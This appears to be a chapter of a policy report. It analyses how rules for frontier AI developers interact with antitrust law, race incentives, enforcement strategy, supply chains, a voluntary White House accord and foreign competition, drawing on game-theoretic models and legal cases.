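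A company's size doesn't reliably predict which rules it will support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's stricter bill. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Microsoft, OpenAI and the much smaller Mistral said they would follow the EU's code of practice. Meta, one of the largest companies in the industry, refused.

Small companies and investors were also divided over the New York bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* lists start-ups, investors and labour groups among the bill's supporters. The American Innovators Network, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that the network planned to spend at least six figures opposing AI bills in the state.

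These positions don't show whether the leaders want protection from competition. A company that sincerely fears an accident and one that wants to burden its rivals would both endorse a rule that puts little burden on them. A company's support for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, such as a ceiling that binds only the most capable model, would be better evidence of its motives. Data on how many new developers reach the frontier after these laws take effect would also help, but the laws are too recent and the developers too few for such data to be informative.

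### When developers agree to slow down

Leading companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but their agreement might violate competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually find agreements between rivals to fix prices or cut output illegal without asking whether they had a good purpose. For most other agreements, courts weigh the effects on competition. A joint pause could fall into either group, because it is partly a safety standard and partly a promise to hold back products that customers want.

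Safety alone is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that the association should take that argument to Congress. Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

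Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, who can agree to be less careful as easily as more careful. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

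A company that independently decides to slow down generally doesn't violate antitrust law, even if it is responding to a rival's slowdown. Developers could in principle maintain the safe pace described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* through such independent decisions, but reaching that pace is difficult. If they met to settle when and how much to slow down, they would risk turning their separate decisions into an agreement.

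A government rule removes most of this problem. If a law orders each developer to stay below a limit, the companies need no agreement with each other. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough to make an agreement between companies legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that such approval would not have made the scheme legal.

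If a law lets the companies choose their own pace and then makes it binding, it could protect the kind of cartel the critics fear. A regulator can reduce that risk by setting the limit on pace itself and keeping each company's test results secret from the others. Congress could also keep the ban on discussing prices and customers, and give the limit an expiry date so that the companies have to justify renewing it.

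## How can rules for a few developers change what the rest do?

A rule for a few developers does the most good if it also makes the others safer. The others might imitate well-connected developers that commit to safety, but this effect looked weak among companies competing for a single prize. Regulators and careful developers can also directly change what the rest gain by cutting corners.

### Punishing careless rivals or rewarding careful ones

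Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added punishment and reward to the two-developer race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A punisher always plays SAFE and slows a rival that has just played UNSAFE, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder also plays SAFE, and speeds up a rival that has just played SAFE, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

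Punishment can work even when it hurts both sides equally. With the usual figures, an unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 and a safe one at 1. Suppose punishing takes 1 off both speeds. The punisher stops dead and the offender still wins, but it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less to it per round. When the prize is large, punishers tend to displace unsafe developers if

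p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/R)

where R is the number of rounds the offender needs to finish. Without punishment, R is 67 and the boundary is 0.78, as before. When R is 198, the boundary falls to 0.60. If punishing takes 1.5 or more off both speeds, nobody finishes, and punishers have the advantage all the way down to 0.33, the bottom of the dilemma zone.

Rewards lower the boundary only if they add more speed to the recipient than the rewarder loses. The boundary for rewarders is 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s), where g is the speed they give and k is the speed they lose. It stays at 0.78 if g and k are equal, but falls to 0.44 if a rewarder gives up 1.5 to add 3 to its rival's speed. Rewarders also stay rare, because a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any earns more than one that gives them.

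In the simulations, punishment reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards did, unless giving a reward slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient far more. At low risk, punishment that slowed the punisher only a little and the target a lot kept developers playing safe when they all preferred speed, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards didn't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, and punishment when it is clear early on that the risk is high.

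That advice is based only on developers' payoffs, so a government that also considers harm to the public would accept more over-regulation. It also assumes that a safe developer stays safe at any speed. In Gan's model, speed itself is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research, so rewarding careful developers with extra speed could increase the risk.

### Promises backed by penalties

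In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a sanction that would apply only where developers want one. Before the race, two developers each decide whether to commit to playing SAFE, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then plays UNSAFE loses speed, but one that refuses to commit can play UNSAFE without penalty.

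The scheme works because a developer that was willing to commit plays UNSAFE if its rival refuses to, so a developer can no longer exploit a careful rival by refusing. When p_r is 0.5, a developer that refuses gets about 38 a round, because both developers race, while two that commit get 51 each. Only a developer that commits and then breaks its commitment could still get the 76 that a lone unsafe developer earned in the original game.

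As the risk p_r falls, racing becomes more attractive, and at about 0.33 developers do equally well by refusing or committing. Developers therefore commit when they would all gain from safety and refuse when they wouldn't, so the regulator doesn't need to know the risk. The developers have to judge it instead, and the scheme doesn't make them consider anyone else's losses.

Han's review compares the results with those of a race without sanctions and one where every unsafe move brings a penalty.

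| Risk to developers | No sanctions | Sanctions for all unsafe play | Sanctions only for breaking a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unsafe, as developers prefer | Safer than developers prefer | Unsafe, as developers prefer |
| Dilemma zone | Mostly unsafe | Safer | Much safer |
| High | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The penalty for cheating has to slow the cheat much more than it slows the punisher. Suppose an honest developer moves at speed 1 and a cheat at 1.5. If punishment takes 1 off the cheat's speed and 0.3 off the punisher's, the punisher wins, at 0.7 to 0.5. If it takes 1 off both, the punisher stops and the cheat wins, and some cheats survive in the simulations. An outside institution could instead impose the penalty without slowing the honest developer. Han and colleagues found that this worked about as well, but less well in the dilemma zone when the penalty was only 0.5, which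 leaves a cheat moving as fast as its honest rival.

This scheme is hard to combine with a law that binds only the leader. If the leader has to be safe whatever its rivals do, it can't threaten to race when a follower refuses to commit. A duty that depended on serious rivals also committing would restore the threat, but it would release the leader as soon as one of them refused. With five developers at the frontier, one refusal might release all the others from their commitments. The paper models only pairs of developers and leaves larger groups to future work.

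### Making an example of a few violators

Regulators can catch and punish only some violations, so they have to choose where to look. Harrington (1988) modelled a regulator that watches past violators more closely than other firms.

Suppose complying with a safety rule costs a developer $10 million a year and the law caps the fine at $8 million. Even if the regulator inspected everyone every year, developers would rather pay the fine. Now suppose the regulator normally inspects each developer one year in five, but once it catches a developer breaking the rule, it inspects that developer every year until the developer has had five years without a violation.

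A developer under close watch could keep cheating and pay an $8 million fine every year. Or it could comply for five years, at a total cost of $50 million, and return to the ordinary group. There it could cheat for five years on average before paying another $8 million fine. This ten-year cycle costs $5.8 million a year, which is cheaper than paying the fine every year. The developer therefore complies half the time, even though the fine alone would not have persuaded it to.

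The incentive is the prospect of lighter inspection years later. So a developer that expects the race to end in three years has no reason to build a five-year record and will pay the fines instead.

Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) argued that a regulator with a limited capacity to punish can get more compliance by concentrating its punishments than by spreading them. Suppose ten developers each save $10 million a year by violating a rule, the fine is $30 million, and the regulator can prosecute only two of them a year. If all ten violate the rule and the regulator picks two at random, each developer's expected fine is $6 million, which is less than it saves, so all ten keep violating the rule.

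Suppose the regulator instead publishes a ranked list and promises to prosecute the two highest-ranked violators. The top two developers would be certain to be fined $30 million if they broke the rules, so they comply. The lawyers are then free to prosecute the third and fourth, who comply for the same reason, and so on down the list. All ten comply, so the regulator prosecutes nobody.

Once compliance is widespread, the regulator no longer needs the list. If only five developers violate the rule, random prosecution gives each an expected fine of $12 million, which is enough to deter them. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* describes such a tipping point from Kleiman's work and recommends warning potential violators first, then swiftly punishing a few. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes, also treats direct communication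 with the people concerned as a key part of the method.

The example depends on the regulator seeing every violation without inspections. Dangerous shortcuts at an AI developer are often hidden, so the regulator would have to keep inspecting the top two developers to know they were complying, and would never get to the third. If an inspection found a violation only 30% of the time, the expected fine would be $9 million and even the top developer would cheat. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* reports similar limits in wildlife protection, where violations are hard to detect and offenders find ways to avoid capture.

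Serious lapses may also be rare, which leaves the regulator with few past violators to watch and few chances to show that it will enforce its rules. If a lapse causes an irreversible disaster, a fine comes too late to prevent the harm.

Concentrated enforcement suits rules whose violations are easy to see, such as requirements to publish a safety plan or let an auditor in. To catch hidden dangers, the regulator needs inspectors inside each company before anything goes wrong. Only five to ten developers are at the frontier, so it might be able to place inspectors in all of them.

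### Whom to bind in the supply chain

Many companies outside the frontier build their products on a frontier developer's model, so a rule for that developer can also affect the safety of those products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) compares rules for the developer of a general-purpose model with rules for the firms that adapt it to uses such as medical screening.

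In the simplest version of their model, the developer makes the general-purpose model safe to some level, and one firm that adapts it can then add more safety. The two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the general-purpose model, the finished product, or both.

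For example, suppose each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units. The table shows what happens under different minimum safety requirements.

| Rule | Safety of the general-purpose model | Safety of the finished product | Developer's payoff | Adapting firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
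| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.9 for the finished product | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Floor of 1.3 for the finished product | 0.16 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.6 for the general-purpose model | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Both of the last two floors | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The floor of 0.9 makes the product less safe than it was without a rule. The developer knows that the adapting firm must now reach 0.9 whatever the developer does, so it stops spending on safety and leaves all the safety work to the firm. In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1 for the finished product backfires this way. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one improves safety but takes away nearly all of the adapting firm's profit.

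Minimum safety standards for both firms leave each better off than no regulation. Each would like the finished product to be safer but can't rely on the other to do its share. Because the law requires both to meet the standards, each can count on the other.

The example fixes an even split of revenue, but Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule. They find that weak rules for adapting firms alone backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that, without regulation, the developer would have spent something on safety and the adapting firm would have made a profit. In their own example with three adapting firms, a safety floor for those firms alone made two of the three products less safe, while a floor for the developer alone made all three slightly safer.

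This supports regulating frontier developers even when the harm would come from someone else's product. But the model assumes that adapting firms can only add safety. In practice, someone who downloads an AI model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a rule for the original developer carries over less reliably to models whose weights are released. Also, a floor for adapting firms can reduce the developer's safety spending only if customers pay more for safer products. Otherwise, the developer in this version would spend nothing on safety to begin with.

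### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
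- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The accord therefore lacks the sanctions that made voluntary commitments work in the race model. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's reputation could serve as punishment. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so customers and rivals might never learn that a signatory had failed an audit.

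Five of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's safety index signed the accord. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it supplies chips to other developers, and a chip supplier could slow a careless developer while giving up less than a rival would. None of the accord's four layers includes this step.

Gan argues that the accord leaves the race unchanged, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. In his main example, if the chance of winning the prize didn't depend on finishing early, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, even without a common rule. That is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. But this share depends on the order in which the changes are calculated. If each developer first had to take into account all the danger it creates, removing the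 reward for speed would account for only 39% of the improvement.

Audits could still lead companies to do more safety research, although in Gan's model faster racing cancels some of the benefit.

The conclusion that the race won't slow follows almost directly from the model's design, because the accord doesn't restrict how much computing power developers use for capability research. Gan acknowledges that the model can't measure how well audits and oversight work. If an auditor found a dangerous fault and the board delayed the AI model, the accord would slow that company despite having no rule about speed.

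In his model, the race would also slow if all developers published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and their findings would reach rivals abroad.

The accord was still voluntary when Gan wrote in November. He cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the signatories' meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but Congress had not done so by early November. Even if the four steps became law, companies would still choose their own speed.

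### Developers abroad

All six signatories are American, and critics of regulation object that restraint at home helps developers in other countries, especially China. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this objection rests on three doubtful assumptions.

Abiri disputes the claim that a country that deregulates will gain a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also doubts that safety rules slow innovation a great deal, citing a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Finally, he rejects the idea that moving faster makes a country more secure. He argues that deregulation leaves it more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, because dangerous abilities spread quickly and nobody has put safeguards in place.

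This reply is convincing for audits and reporting duties, which needn't take much time, but less so for a limit on speed, which is meant to slow development. Fast catch-up weakens the case for a pause as well as the case for racing, since a country with a short lead can't pause for long without losing it.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The paper's reason is that much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. Gan's model of two countries also estimates that catching up would take a year, but it builds on the same group's scenario, so it doesn't provide independent support.

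The proposal offers four ways to slow American companies.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could prepare training data for later and keep making models more efficient |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | It gains most of its time early on, when models are less dangerous |
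| Older models for AI research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to judge which work counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Stay below a level of risk that outside assessors estimate | Estimates are subjective, and companies or governments may put pressure on the assessors |

The authors would start with the pause, which is simplest, then choose either the minimum shares or the rule on older models, and work towards the risk ceiling, which they consider best if assessors are competent. They wrote the proposal in under a week and call it tentative.

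Under the second option, a company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. An auditor may not be able to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. But a company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work if its rivals can read the results.

The proposal suggests, as an example, a risk ceiling that averages about 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, that gives a 42% chance of catastrophe, compared with the 75% the proposal assumes for development at full speed. If the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months at the same monthly risk, the total would be 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore has to become stricter as the period gets longer or as more companies reach the frontier.

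AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the United States to slow down even if China doesn't agree to do the same. China might follow voluntarily, because it also wants to avoid a disaster. The American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced, and American companies would have time to improve their security. If China were about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

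That last point resembles the voluntary commitments in which a careful developer races if its rival refuses to join. It gives China a reason to hold back, provided China also prefers joint restraint to a race. But the United States might misjudge China's position, as the US Air Force misjudged the number of Soviet missiles, and start racing to overcome a Chinese lead that doesn't exist.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. The proposal favours slowing most when models are very capable, because extra time is then most valuable for safety. In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly risk ceiling slowed development most at that stage, which let the follower catch up when the danger was greatest. The proposal concedes that acting alone would gain the United States at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

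There is no world government to force foreign developers to join such an agreement. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary body that would help developers share computing power and data, and charge them a fee to fund safety research. Developers would join because sharing would be worth more to them than the fee. But sharing would also speed up their AI development, and Kapelko shows that the scheme can fail if the research it funds makes models more capable as well as safer.

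### Duties that begin at the frontier

A domestic follower is easier to bring under a rule than a foreign one, but the rule may come too late. If a legislature takes a year to respond to the leader's dangerous model, a follower seven months behind will have an equally capable one for five months before the law takes effect. Letting officials designate developers would be faster, provided someone notices the follower in time. An accord with named signatories covers a new frontier developer only if that developer agrees to sign.

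A law can avoid the delay by setting out in advance which duties apply to any developer that reaches the frontier. California and New York already do this for transparency and incident reports. The same approach could work for limits on speed.

A limit that applied to a follower as soon as it drew level with the leader would also change incentives before that point. Without the limit, a follower that catches up with a restrained leader may gain by racing past it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. The limit would remove that option, and the leader could slow down with less fear that a domestic rival would overtake it.

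Some limits suit newcomers better than others. A laboratory that sells nothing could not use 70% of its computing power for outside customers, so AI Futures Project's minimum shares would stop its research unless the law made an exception. The rule about older models would disrupt newcomers less. A follower that does its research with a leader's year-old model could continue to do so, and the limit would affect it only when it had a new model good enough to speed up its own work.

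Developers still need some warning before automatic duties begin, because they can't hire a safety team and arrange an audit on the day they cross a threshold. But if the law gives them a year to comply after crossing it, they can operate for that year without meeting the duties. The law could instead require developers to notify the regulator when they order the computing power for a frontier training run. The developer and the regulator would then have months to prepare before the full duties began.
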